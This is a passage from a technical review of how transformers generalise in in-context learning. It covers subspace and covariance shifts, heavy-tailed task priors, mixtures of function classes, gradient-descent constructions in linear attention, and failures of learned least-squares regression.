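where r is the dimension of the subspace, here 5. Without noise, r is also the error of always answering zero. At 30° the model therefore has a quarter of that error, at 45° half and at 90° all of it. The formula for a(λ) explains this. With long prompts, the model recovers everything inside the training subspace and nothing outside it, so it loses the part of the test vector that sticks out. A six-layer transformer with prompts of 150 examples had the same error.

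They then added a second training subspace at right angles to the first, and drew each training task from one or the other. The test subspaces lay at various angles between the two, so their vectors combined components that had never occurred together in training. Linear attention can handle all of these combinations. With five dimensions per subspace and no noise, Kwon and colleagues' bound guarantees that 100 examples bring its error below a tenth of the error from always answering zero. The transformer's error also fell nearly to zero at every angle.

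For linear attention, the reason is again that only second moments matter. Averaged over both subspaces, the training tasks have the same λ in all 10 directions, and the matrix does not record which components occurred together.

Similar results held for curves. When the training functions were all multiples of one cosine wave, a transformer's error grew as two other waves made up more of the test functions. When each training prompt used one of the three waves, the transformer could predict any mixture of them. The pattern was the same when three polynomials replaced the waves.

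In their paper on the training plateau, Kwon and colleagues tilted the test subspace out of the 10-dimensional span of the two training subspaces (all linear combinations of their vectors). The error again grew with sin²θ, for both linear attention and a transformer. They call this "a fundamental limitation" of in-context learning. Both papers suggest that in-context learning generalises beyond its training distribution when the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks.

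The narrow caps show that this condition isn't enough. Ten vectors from a 15° cap almost certainly span all 10 dimensions, so Goddard and colleagues' test tasks were all in the span of the training tasks, yet models trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Short prompts can't explain the failure, since 10 noiseless examples determine w and the prompts had 50. It may matter that the subspaces are centred on zero, so w and −w are equally common in training, whereas all the vectors in a narrow cap point roughly the same way, and a transformer can learn to rely on that.

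Whether a transformer can learn a task does not depend only on whether the task had a positive probability in training. To avoid a degenerate distribution, Kwon and colleagues gave their training vectors a tiny variance, 0.00001, in the missing directions. Because the examples were noiseless, an exact Bayesian predictor could have used this variance to identify any weight vector after 20 examples, however unlikely the vector was. The transformer still failed on vectors in these directions after 150 examples, presumably because handling them would have made almost no difference to its training loss. It generalised worse than the Bayesian predictor for its training distribution, whereas the transformers trained on wide caps generalised better than theirs.

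A small change to the trained weights lets linear attention cover a second subspace. Kwon and colleagues prove that adding a suitable matrix of rank r is enough when that subspace has r dimensions.

### Strong and weak directions

Training tasks may also cover every direction but vary most in different directions from the test tasks. A rough way to measure this mismatch is to divide the variance of the test tasks in each direction by that of the training tasks and average the results. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the average is 1. If the variances are swapped, it is 1.67. If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, it is 0.67, which is a better score than when the variances are the same.

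Letey and colleagues derived an exact version for linear attention with many inputs. The part of the error that depends on how the two distributions line up is

$$\langle C_{\text{test}},\mathcal{K}\rangle=\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\right)$$

Here C_test is the covariance matrix of the test tasks, d is the number of inputs, and 𝒦 gives a penalty for each direction. The rest of the error depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The matrix 𝒦 has the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the training tasks, but the penalty is smallest in the direction in which the training tasks vary most and grows as that variation shrinks. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering when there are more than d² training prompts and conjecture that it always holds.

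Unlike the simple ratio, 𝒦 accounts for noise, prompt length and the limited number of training tasks and prompts. With unlimited training data, the penalty reduces to (1 − a)², the square of the share that the model fails to recover.

The measure also predicted the error of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and 20 inputs. Across many test distributions, its rank correlation with the error was 0.99, where 1 means that both put the distributions in the same order. Centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between matrices, reached only 0.39. But the simple ratio, which compares the strengths of the directions, reached 0.96, so the corrections add little here. The test was also fairly easy, because the training and test tasks always had the same main directions and differed only in how strong these were.

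The theory shows when extra training tasks increase the error. In simulations with 120 inputs, Letey and colleagues tested linear attention on tasks that lay entirely in one direction. When this direction was strong in training, more training tasks steadily reduced the error. When it was weak, more tasks could increase it. This is probably partly because a model trained on more tasks learns to use more directions, and each one adds some sampling error from the prompt, even when the test task has no component in that direction.

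Training on the test distribution isn't always best. Letey and colleagues calculated the error for tasks whose variance in each direction fell off as a power of that direction's rank. When there were few training tasks, the error was lower if the variance fell off more steeply in training than in the test, because the model learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. The error rose again if the fall-off was too steep, and the advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

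### Rare and extreme tasks

Even when the training tasks cover the whole space, extreme ones may be too rare for the model to learn from. How rare they are depends on the tails of the distribution. In one dimension, a normal distribution produces a value more than five standard deviations from the mean about once in 1.7 million draws. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance does so about once in 310 draws.

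Azizian and Hasan, in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe the tails by asking which moments of the task distribution are finite. Their theory requires that for some whole number q of at least 2,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{q}<\infty$$

where θ is the task, for example a weight vector. The heavier the tails, the smaller the largest possible q. For Student-t distributions with three, five and 10 degrees of freedom, it is 2, 4 and 9. For a normal distribution, every q works.

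They prove two bounds, which pull in opposite directions. One covers how quickly an ideal Bayesian predictor identifies a task from the prompt. After T examples, the expected distance between the tasks it still considers plausible and the true task θ\* is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T}$$

plus a term of order (log T)/T that hardly depends on the prior π. Tasks with low prior density therefore take longer to identify. At five standard deviations from the mean, the logarithm is about 13.4 for the normal distribution and 7.0 for the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. By this measure, the heavy-tailed prior needs about half as many examples there.

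The other bound limits how much higher a model's error can be on new tasks from the training distribution than on the limited number of tasks it was trained on. The bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of training tasks. It grows with sequence length and with how strongly later items in a sequence depend on earlier ones.

Heavy tails matter most when the bound must hold with near certainty. Reducing the allowed chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes the bound 10 times as large when q = 2 but only about 1.7 times as large when q = 9. These bounds are upper limits, so they suggest but don't prove that heavy-tailed training needs more tasks.

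Azizian and Hasan trained a six-layer transformer on linear functions of eight inputs, using noisy prompts of 64 examples. They drew the training functions' weights from a normal distribution or from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, all with the same variance. They drew the test functions' weights from a normal distribution whose mean they moved progressively further from zero. With unlimited training tasks, training on the normal distribution gave the lowest error for small shifts, while training on the heavier-tailed Student-t distributions did better for large ones. The Student-t distributions lost this advantage when there were few training tasks.

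Making the training weights larger overall didn't have the same effect. When Azizian and Hasan increased the variance of a normal prior, error rose on unshifted tasks and hardly changed on shifted ones. Counting rare tasks more heavily in the training loss helped slightly for large shifts.

The experiments support the practical claim better than the explanation. For normally distributed weights, the ideal Bayesian predictor is ridge regression, and its error in the same tests stayed constant as the shift grew. With 64 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, a weight vector of length 10, more than three times the typical length, adds only about 0.002 to ridge regression's error, compared with about 0.04 from the noise. Slow identification by the ideal predictor therefore can't explain why the transformer trained on normal weights did so badly on large shifts. More likely, the transformer never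 learned to imitate ridge regression for weights that large, because training rarely included them. Heavy tails would then help by making extreme tasks more common in training.

The effects varied between problems. Azizian and Hasan also trained transformers on random processes that drift back towards a mean, where heavy-tailed priors improved performance on shifted tasks with little loss on ordinary ones. In linear regression, generalised normal priors, which have lighter tails than the Student-t, made only a modest difference.

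The clearest evidence of how the number of training tasks affects error comes from random processes in which each value depends on the whole past. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong, even without any shift, but made almost no difference when it was weak.

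## Training on several kinds of function at once

In most of the experiments so far, the training functions all came from one class, so the model only had to infer which function in that class generated the examples in the prompt. When training mixes several classes, the model also has to infer the class. The posterior-mean argument still applies, because a mixture of classes is a prior with several components.

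### Weighting the classes

Let π_c be the share of training prompts that come from class c, and let the inputs have the same distribution in every class. After the examples D, the best prediction for a query x is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid D]=\sum_c P(c\mid D)\,m_c(x,D),\qquad P(c\mid D)=\frac{\pi_c\,p(D\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\,p(D\mid c')}$$

Here m_c is the prediction of the best rule for class c alone, and p(D | c) is the probability of the examples averaged over all functions in that class. The ideal predictor therefore averages the predictions of these rules, giving more weight to classes under which the examples are more likely.

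Suppose half the training functions are lines, y = ax, and half are waves, y = b cos(πx). Both a and b are standard normal, and each y includes normal noise with a variance of 0.04. The examples are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the query is x = 2.

| Examples | Probability of a line | Line rule | Wave rule | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.92 | −0.96 | 0.48 |
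| (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.94 | −0.96 | 1.80 |

Both classes are equally likely to produce the first example, so the best prediction is halfway between their two very different answers. The second example is informative because every wave passes through zero at x = 0.5. A wave would need noise of 2.5 standard deviations to produce an output of 0.5 there, while the line fitted to the first example predicts 0.48. A third example at (1.5, 1.5) would reduce the probability of a wave to less than one in a trillion.

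The ideal predictor does only slightly worse when it isn't told the class. Its log loss, which scores predicted probabilities, rises by at most log₂(1/π_c) bits in total over a prompt, where π_c is the class's share of the training prompts. This limit is one bit for a class that supplies half the prompts and 6.6 bits for one that supplies 1%.

### Dense and sparse functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, measured this drawback in transformers with the architecture of Garg and colleagues. They used about a billion training prompts, built from linear functions of 20 inputs. They trained one model on dense functions, a second on 2-sparse functions, which have only two nonzero weights, and a third on an even mixture of the two. They scaled the functions so that outputs from both classes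 were typically the same size.

With 16 examples, the mixed model did almost as well on each class as the specialist for that class. The specialists did badly on each other's functions, although both classes are linear. Uneven mixtures also worked unless one class had a trivial share, and the small remaining gap closed quickly as prompts got longer. Mixing dense linear functions with small ReLU networks gave similar results.

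The mixed model can't have told dense from sparse functions by fit alone, because a dense function has 20 weights and some choice of them fits any 16 examples perfectly, even examples from a sparse function. But a random dense function would almost never produce outputs that two coordinates are enough to fit, so when two are enough, the sparse class is much more probable by Bayes' rule. Identifying the class matters because three noiseless examples can determine a 2-sparse function, whereas least squares still has an expected error of 0.2 after 16, on the usual scale.

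Larger models were generally better at selection. On dense functions, the mixed models with 1.2 million and 9.5 million parameters did about equally well, and only the one with 0.2 million did worse. On sparse functions, both smaller models did clearly worse than the largest.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested functions with other numbers of active coefficients. For very sparse or very dense functions, the mixed model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist. At about four active coefficients, its predictions fell somewhere between those of the two specialists.

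An exact Bayesian predictor would not do this. Without noise, 16 examples from a function with four active coefficients rule out every 2-sparse function, so the predictor should assign all the probability to the dense class. Training almost never included functions with four active coefficients, so it did little to correct the model's predictions for them.

### How a transformer could select an algorithm

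Bayes' rule gives the ideal output but not a way for a transformer to compute it. Bai and colleagues proved that transformers can select among algorithms. They did this by constructing weights that make the selection in two ways.

In the first construction, the network splits the prompt's examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs several algorithms on the training part, measures their errors on the validation part, and averages the predictors whose errors are close to the lowest. In the small example above, it would fit a line and a wave to (1, 1) and check them on (0.5, 0.5), where the line misses by 0.02 and the wave by 0.5. Three layers are enough for the comparison once the algorithms' predictions are available.

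In the second construction, the network first checks whether every output in the prompt is 0 or 1, which a single attention layer with six heads can do. If so, the network uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels. Otherwise, it uses least squares.

Bai and colleagues applied the validation method to linear functions whose noise has one of K possible levels. The ideal predictor here is a weighted average of K ridge regressions, one for each noise level, and the weights depend on the prompt in a complicated way. Their construction avoids calculating these weights. With N examples in the prompt, its error exceeds the ideal by at most something of the order of

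$$\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3}$$

so halving this bound takes eight times as many examples. They also bounded how many training prompts are sufficient to learn such a rule. The main term grows with K³d² for d inputs, which means that doubling the number of noise levels multiplies it by eight. Both are upper limits, and real models may need much less.

In their experiments, a transformer trained on two noise levels came close to the best ridge regression for each level, at every prompt length. After 20 examples, it did better across the two levels than ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Another transformer learned both linear regression and yes-or-no classification, nearly matching least squares on the first and logistic regression on the second. These results show that training can produce selection, but not that the trained networks use validation, because a network that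 approximated the Bayesian weights directly would have much the same error.

### Prompts that fit no training class

The in-between predictions at four active coefficients might mean that a transformer can combine the classes it has learned. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this with functions of a single input, training a model on an even mixture of lines and cosine waves of varying frequency. The model predicted well when the examples came from a line or a wave. When they came from a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable if one component dominated and erratic otherwise. Models trained only on lines or only on waves didn't predict the sum well either.

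Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of squared inputs) and small ReLU networks, then tested each on all three classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model from the transformer's training class to the examples in the prompt. On classes the transformer had not been trained on, its error approached the fitted model's as the prompt grew. A transformer trained on linear functions thus did about as well on quadratic functions as a linear function fitted to the same examples.

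The linear and quadratic models' error on unfamiliar functions also peaked at 20 examples, the number of inputs to each function, just as the error of least squares does on noisy data. This makes it more likely that the models were still applying the rule they learned in training, although similar error curves don't show that the networks ran gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues then trained one transformer on all three classes and tested it on four others: cubic functions, functions of square roots, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. On each class, its error was close to the lowest error of any single-class model. They describe this as selecting a function from the pretraining hypothesis space (the set of functions covered in training) and fitting it to the prompt.

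Their theory analyses the selection in a mixture of linear tasks. Each component α of the mixture has its own typical inputs and its own typical weights. The ideal predictor changes the relative weight of two components from their training shares to

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp\!\big(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w\big)$$

The term Ψ_w favours the component whose typical weights have the lower error on the prompt's examples. Ψ_μ favours the one whose typical inputs are closer to those in the prompt. For long prompts it approaches

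$$\Psi_\mu\to\frac{\lVert\mu_\beta-\mu_*\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_\alpha-\mu_*\rVert^2}{2\sigma_\mu^2}$$

where μ_* is the mean of the prompt's inputs, μ_α and μ_β are the components' typical means, and σ_μ² is how much the mean varies between prompts within a component. If the two components' means are at distances 1 and 2 from the prompt's and σ_μ² is 1, the inputs alone multiply the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. An input shift can therefore lead a model to a rule that fits the examples less well, if training paired that rule with similar inputs.

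Training on more tasks from one class didn't help models with other classes. Wang and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and a million linear weight vectors, and all the models did equally badly on quadratic functions and ReLU networks. Raventós and colleagues never tested new kinds of function, so this result doesn't refute their study, although Wang and colleagues present it as a refutation.

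Transformers handle new output labels more easily than new functions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had a model compute a linear function, round the result and output a vector that served as its label. The vector assigned to each rounded result changed from prompt to prompt. Training on more vectors helped the model use ones it had never seen. When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, training on more vectors no longer helped.

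They found similar limits in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. When it had to assign word vectors to ten classes by a random linear rule, its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the query and repeat its label. In a more natural test, the prompt's sentences could be sorted by sentiment, topic or location, and one of these criteria determined their labels, which were meaningless strings. With more examples, the model increasingly followed that criterion. The result for the random linear rule is weak evidence about new tasks in general, because problems defined on the model's internal word vectors hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

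### What failed sums show

Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of functions than on any general ability built into transformers. The transformers' failure on sums of a line and a wave is poor evidence for this, because the ideal predictor for the same training data also fails on them. Such a sum belongs to neither class, so its prior probability is zero.

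Suppose the true function in the small example from the start of this section is 0.5x + 0.5cos(πx), with standard normal inputs. The best line leaves an average squared error of 0.125 and the best wave leaves 0.25, so each new example typically multiplies the odds in favour of a line by about 4.8. The ideal predictor soon settles on y = 0.5x. Its error then stays at 0.125 however many examples follow, which is a third of the error of always answering zero.

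The transformer's erratic predictions look different from this steady wrong answer. But Yadlowsky and colleagues trained it on data without noise, so Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction for these sums. Their waves could also have almost any frequency, so even a predictor that allowed for some noise might jump between unusual waves that happened to pass near the points.

Their experiment with rare frequencies is a better test of the transformer, because it uses functions that the ideal predictor could learn. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and the chance of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 was less than one in 10 million. The transformer predicted well at common and fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions got much worse as frequencies became extremely rare.

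These waves all had positive prior probability. Frequencies above 5 have a prior probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a penalty of around 25 bits, which precise examples can overcome fairly quickly. The transformer fails at these frequencies where an ideal predictor would succeed, most likely because a few dozen prompts in a billion have almost no effect on training.

Transformers can succeed even on functions that had zero probability under their pretraining distribution. The models trained on wide caps of the sphere did so, as did the transformer that Kwon and colleagues trained on three cosine waves. A rule that selects only one class would fail on mixtures of those waves.

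### Training on some combinations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked how much it helps to include a few combinations in training. They distinguish three levels of generalisation, using "task" for what is here called a function class and "problem" for a set of such classes:

- *Within a task*, the model predicts new functions from a class it trained on, such as a new multiple of sin x.
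- *Within a problem*, it trains on some combinations of classes and predicts others.
- *Between problems*, it trains only on single classes and predicts combinations.

The single classes were multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. A baseline model trained on these four and on sin 3x. A second model trained on the same four and on sums of sin x and sin 2x with varying weights. Both trained on five classes and the same amount of data. The table gives their average squared errors after 31 to 40 examples, along with the error of random guesses from the function's range.

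| Test function | Baseline | Trained on one sum | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x + sin 2x (trained sum) | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| cos x + cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| sin 2x + cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
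| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

The second model's average error on the sums it had not trained on was 0.0017, compared with 0.051 for the baseline. Training on one sum thus reduced the error on the others about thirtyfold. It also roughly doubled the error on single waves, though that error was very small to begin with. The baseline did better on only one sum, sin x + cos x, which is a shifted wave of the same frequency.

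The second model generalised beyond its prior. Its training data, like the baseline's, gave the other sums zero probability, so the ideal predictor for either training set would fail on them. Regression on the waves themselves, with a separate weight for each, handles every sum. Training on a single sum may have pushed the model towards something like this, although a rule specialised to that sum would have had a lower training loss.

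The baseline did poorly, whereas Kwon and colleagues' transformer could predict mixtures without having been trained on any. Both experiments used waves of fixed frequency, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

Products of waves were harder. Zhang and colleagues trained models on zero, one, two or four kinds of product, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Two test products were absent from training throughout:

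| Kinds of product in training | Error on sin x · cos 2x | Error on the product of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.0076 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.0066 | 0.0090 |
| 4 | 0.0022 | 0.0070 |

Adding the first product to training reduced the error the most, both on sin x · cos 2x and on the product of all four waves. Adding more products brought the error on sin x · cos 2x down to a tenth of its original level, but helped much less with the four-wave product.

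When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3 model only on simple functions, it failed on one function nested inside another, despite its large-scale pretraining on text. Including a few kinds of nested function in fine-tuning was enough for it to learn others from a prompt.

### API calls and translation

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practical tasks. In the first, a Llama-2 model had to fulfil requests by calling APIs, the interfaces through which programs use outside services. They trained a baseline model on requests that need one call, and a second model on a mix of these and requests that need several calls, keeping the total number of samples the same. They then tested both models on combinations of APIs that neither had seen in training.

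On requests that need several calls, the baseline's accuracy rose from 24.1% without examples in the prompt to 26.3% with 16 examples of such requests, a gain of 2.2 points. The second model's rose 3.0 points, from 29.0% to 32.0%, so most of its lead came from ordinary training rather than better use of the prompt. Without examples, it also did slightly better than the baseline on requests that need one call, 28.9% against 28.1%.

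For translation, they trained models from scratch on English and German text, then fine-tuned some on ordinary sentence pairs and one on sentences that mixed the two languages, paired with German translations. This mixed-language model had not been trained to translate mixed sentences into English. On that task it scored 35.7 without examples in the prompt and 37.7 with them on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100. The model fine-tuned on German-to-English pairs scored 33.3 and 34.7, so again most of the benefit of mixed training was already there without examples. But the mixed-language model did worse on ordinary German sentences, scoring 23.1 without examples, compared with 25.9 for the German-to-English model.

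## Whether the model has learned a general algorithm

A transformer trained on linear functions has nearly the same error as least squares on prompts like those it was trained on. Other procedures could also match least squares on those prompts. To find out which procedure the model has learned, researchers change the inputs but keep the functions linear.

Least squares estimates the weights as

$$\hat w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

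where the rows of X are the example inputs. Suppose every input becomes c times as large. The outputs grow by c as well, so Xᵀy grows by c², the inverse shrinks by c², and the estimate stays the same. The inverse makes a similar correction when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If the examples are noiseless and cover every direction, the answer is exact for any input scale or covariance. A network that fails after such an input shift is therefore not computing least squares on those prompts.

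The model could still be following some other textbook method, such as gradient descent with a fixed step size, which only works for inputs within a certain range of sizes.

### Gradient descent in one layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer fits a model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent, while its own weights stay fixed. They showed that a single layer of linear attention is enough for one step.

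Gradient descent on N examples reduces the loss

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives the weights on the left below. The prediction for a query x_q is on the right:

$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad w_1\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

The prediction is a sum of the y's, each multiplied by a dot product between an example input and the query. Linear attention computes sums of this kind. Each example enters the layer as one vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query enters as (x_q, 0). The layer's weights can then be set as follows:

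1. The "key" and "query" matrices keep the x part of each vector and drop the y part, so comparing an example with the query gives xᵢ·x_q.
2. The "value" matrix keeps only yᵢ.
3. The output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N and adds it to the empty slot in the query's vector.

That slot now holds the gradient descent prediction. To allow for more steps, the full construction reverses the sign in the output matrix, so the layer subtracts the first step's prediction from each example's y. The next layer works on the remainder, and a final change of sign gives the prediction.

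One step of gradient descent is a crude method that can get even the sign of the answer wrong. Take the prompt (1, 1) → 1, (2, 1) → 3 with the query (0, 3), for which least squares gives the correct answer, −3. The query's dot product with each input is 3, so the sum weighted by the labels is 1 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 12. Averaging over the two examples and multiplying by the step size η gives a prediction of 6η, which is positive for every positive η.

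von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training finds these weights. They trained one linear attention layer on noiseless linear functions of 10 inputs, each between −1 and 1, with 10 examples per prompt. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average. On 10,000 new tasks, the two gave almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, von Oswald and colleagues could even average the trained weights with the constructed ones without changing the loss. When they widened the range of the inputs, the trained layer's error rose quickly, and so did that of gradient descent.

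This is convincing evidence about that layer, but the layer could have learned few other algorithms. Apart from two extra terms, it can only multiply the average of the yᵢxᵢ by a fixed matrix. Because the training inputs treated all coordinates alike, the best matrix was a multiple of the identity, and that multiple acts as a step size. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that training linear attention with infinitesimally small steps reaches the best weights from a suitable starting point. With 20 standard normal input coordinates and 40 examples per training prompt, the step size is 0.66, and it stays the same for every prompt the model later receives.

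Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. von Oswald and colleagues could describe them by adding a correction, which changes the inputs before each step:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here the columns of X are the prompt's inputs. The correction shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.25 and 0.09, so their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, and gradient descent converges faster. Because the correction depends on the inputs in the prompt, it partly replaces the matrix inverse used in least squares.

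A two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers matched this method closely, including on inputs outside the training range. So did a five-layer model, once the researchers tuned η and γ separately for each step. But averaging the five-layer model's weights with the constructed ones now increased the loss, so there was weaker evidence that training had found the construction itself. Models with softmax attention and layer normalisation, which standard transformers use, also matched the method less closely.

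### Changes the transformer handles well

Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer model on several kinds of prompt that differed from its training prompts. Its usual error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

In one test, each coordinate had the same sign in all the examples, such as positive for the first and negative for the second. The query's signs were random, so it was almost always in a different orthant (the region with a given combination of signs) from the examples. The error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. The second figure is about seven times the usual error at 40 examples, but still far lower than averaging the nearest examples could achieve.

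In another test, all the inputs lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, where least squares needs only 10 examples. The model's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20, so it reached low error with about half the usual number of examples. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the model correctly handles inputs that are linear combinations of one another. The model had trained on somewhat similar inputs, because its curriculum began with inputs confined to a few coordinates. But that phase ended after 30,000 of the 500,000 training steps, and the test subspaces did not align with the coordinate axes.

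The model also behaved sensibly when the query was unusual:

- When the query was at right angles to every example input, the examples contained no information about the answer. The model predicted something close to zero, which is the best guess.
- When the query repeated one of the example inputs, the error was 0.001 after only 10 examples.
- When only the query changed in size, the error hardly increased for queries up to twice as large or 16 times as small.

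Garg and colleagues conclude that the model has learned linear regression with some generality. These tests support this conclusion, because a method that relied on similar examples would have failed several of them.

### Changes of scale

The results were more mixed when Garg and colleagues multiplied all the weights or all the inputs by a constant. The table gives the errors after 40 examples, when least squares has zero error in every case.

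| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.028 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Tripling the weights and tripling the inputs have the same effect on the size of the outputs. Yet the error was about 20 times higher with tripled inputs, and 250 times higher when the inputs rather than the weights were a third of their usual size. Unfamiliar output sizes therefore can't be the main cause. (Errors on the scaled prompts also need a different baseline. With inputs cut to a third, the squares of the correct answers are a ninth as large. If the errors in the table are divided only by 20, as in the main experiment, always answering zero would score 0.11 there, and the model's 0.30 is worse than that.)

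Linear attention can fail on rescaled inputs because it uses a fixed matrix where least squares uses an inverse computed from the prompt's inputs. When the inputs are multiplied by c, nothing cancels the extra factor of c². Zhang and colleagues show that on long prompts the prediction becomes c² times the correct answer, or nine times for tripled inputs. Multiplying the target function's weights by c instead multiplies the prediction by c, as it should. The transformer of Garg and colleagues is much more accurate on large inputs, but it has the same weakness.

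The model also fell short of least squares on inputs with a skewed covariance. Garg and colleagues made the variance fall with the square of a direction's rank, so that it was 400 times larger in the first direction than in the twentieth. The model's error matched that of least squares for the first 10 examples, then levelled off. Larger models did better on most of the altered prompts, including these, but size had no clear effect on errors with scaled inputs.

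Transformers also tolerate larger weights only up to a point. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tested a trained 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems whose weights, and hence outputs, were ten times as large as usual, with inputs drawn as before. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. Scaling the outputs by ten accounts for a factor of only 100, so the squared error relative to the squared outputs grew a millionfold. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept about the same precision, because its step size depends only on the inputs.

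The study traces part of the problem to multiplication, which every step of gradient descent requires. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. The researchers also proved that one layer of single-head softmax attention can't square its inputs exactly. This is consistent with the work of Bai and colleagues, whose construction approximates least squares to any desired precision, because they used a modified form of attention and did not require exactness.

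A network can learn something much closer to a general algorithm if it is trained on the algorithm's steps. The same researchers trained networks built from additions and multiplications to output the result of a gradient descent step instead of the answer to the regression problem. One of these networks reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹³ when applied repeatedly, and its error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's on unfamiliar outputs. Such networks reached only about 10⁻⁵ when trained in the usual way, on answers alone. A network trained that way can answer training prompts accurately without learning a procedure that works elsewhere.

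### Directions missing from the inputs

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reversed the subspace test of Garg and colleagues by restricting the inputs during training and widening them in the test. Their transformer had the same design, with 12 layers and 20-dimensional inputs, but every training input lay in one 10-dimensional subspace. They tested it on inputs from that subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and from the whole space.

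The transformer did well on inputs inside the training subspace and much worse on inputs outside it, while least squares worked on all of them. The transformer's error rose steadily as the researchers blended in more of the unfamiliar directions. When they removed the unfamiliar part of the inputs and applied least squares to the rest, the errors differed from the transformer's, which suggests that the model was not running least squares while ignoring those directions. The transformer failed in nearly the same way when they restricted the weights instead of the inputs, and Kwon and colleagues found similar failures for missing task directions.

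These results rule out that the network as a whole computes least squares, but they are weaker evidence about the procedure inside it. Training gave the network almost no information about how to read inputs along the missing directions, so even a general procedure in the later layers could have received garbled inputs. Garg and colleagues' model, which was trained on all 20 dimensions, handled randomly chosen subspaces without difficulty.

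Hill and colleagues also point out that, given enough examples, least squares is several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer even on familiar prompts. This gap matters less than it may appear to, because least squares is exact on noiseless data apart from rounding, and any approximate method compares poorly with it. Ridge regression did too in their experiment.

Hill and colleagues then looked for signs of the failure in the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the vectors from which the model reads its predictions and found the main directions in which those vectors vary. On training-like prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same from one prompt to the next. On prompts from the orthogonal subspace, the variation spread over more directions, which changed between prompts. They call the stable pair a spectral signature.

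One study measured how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched a reference pair and marked out the region that should contain 95% of training-like prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside it, compared with 19% from the orthogonal subspace. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on what the model trained on rather than a peculiarity of the subspace. Prompts with a clearer signature also tended to have lower errors.

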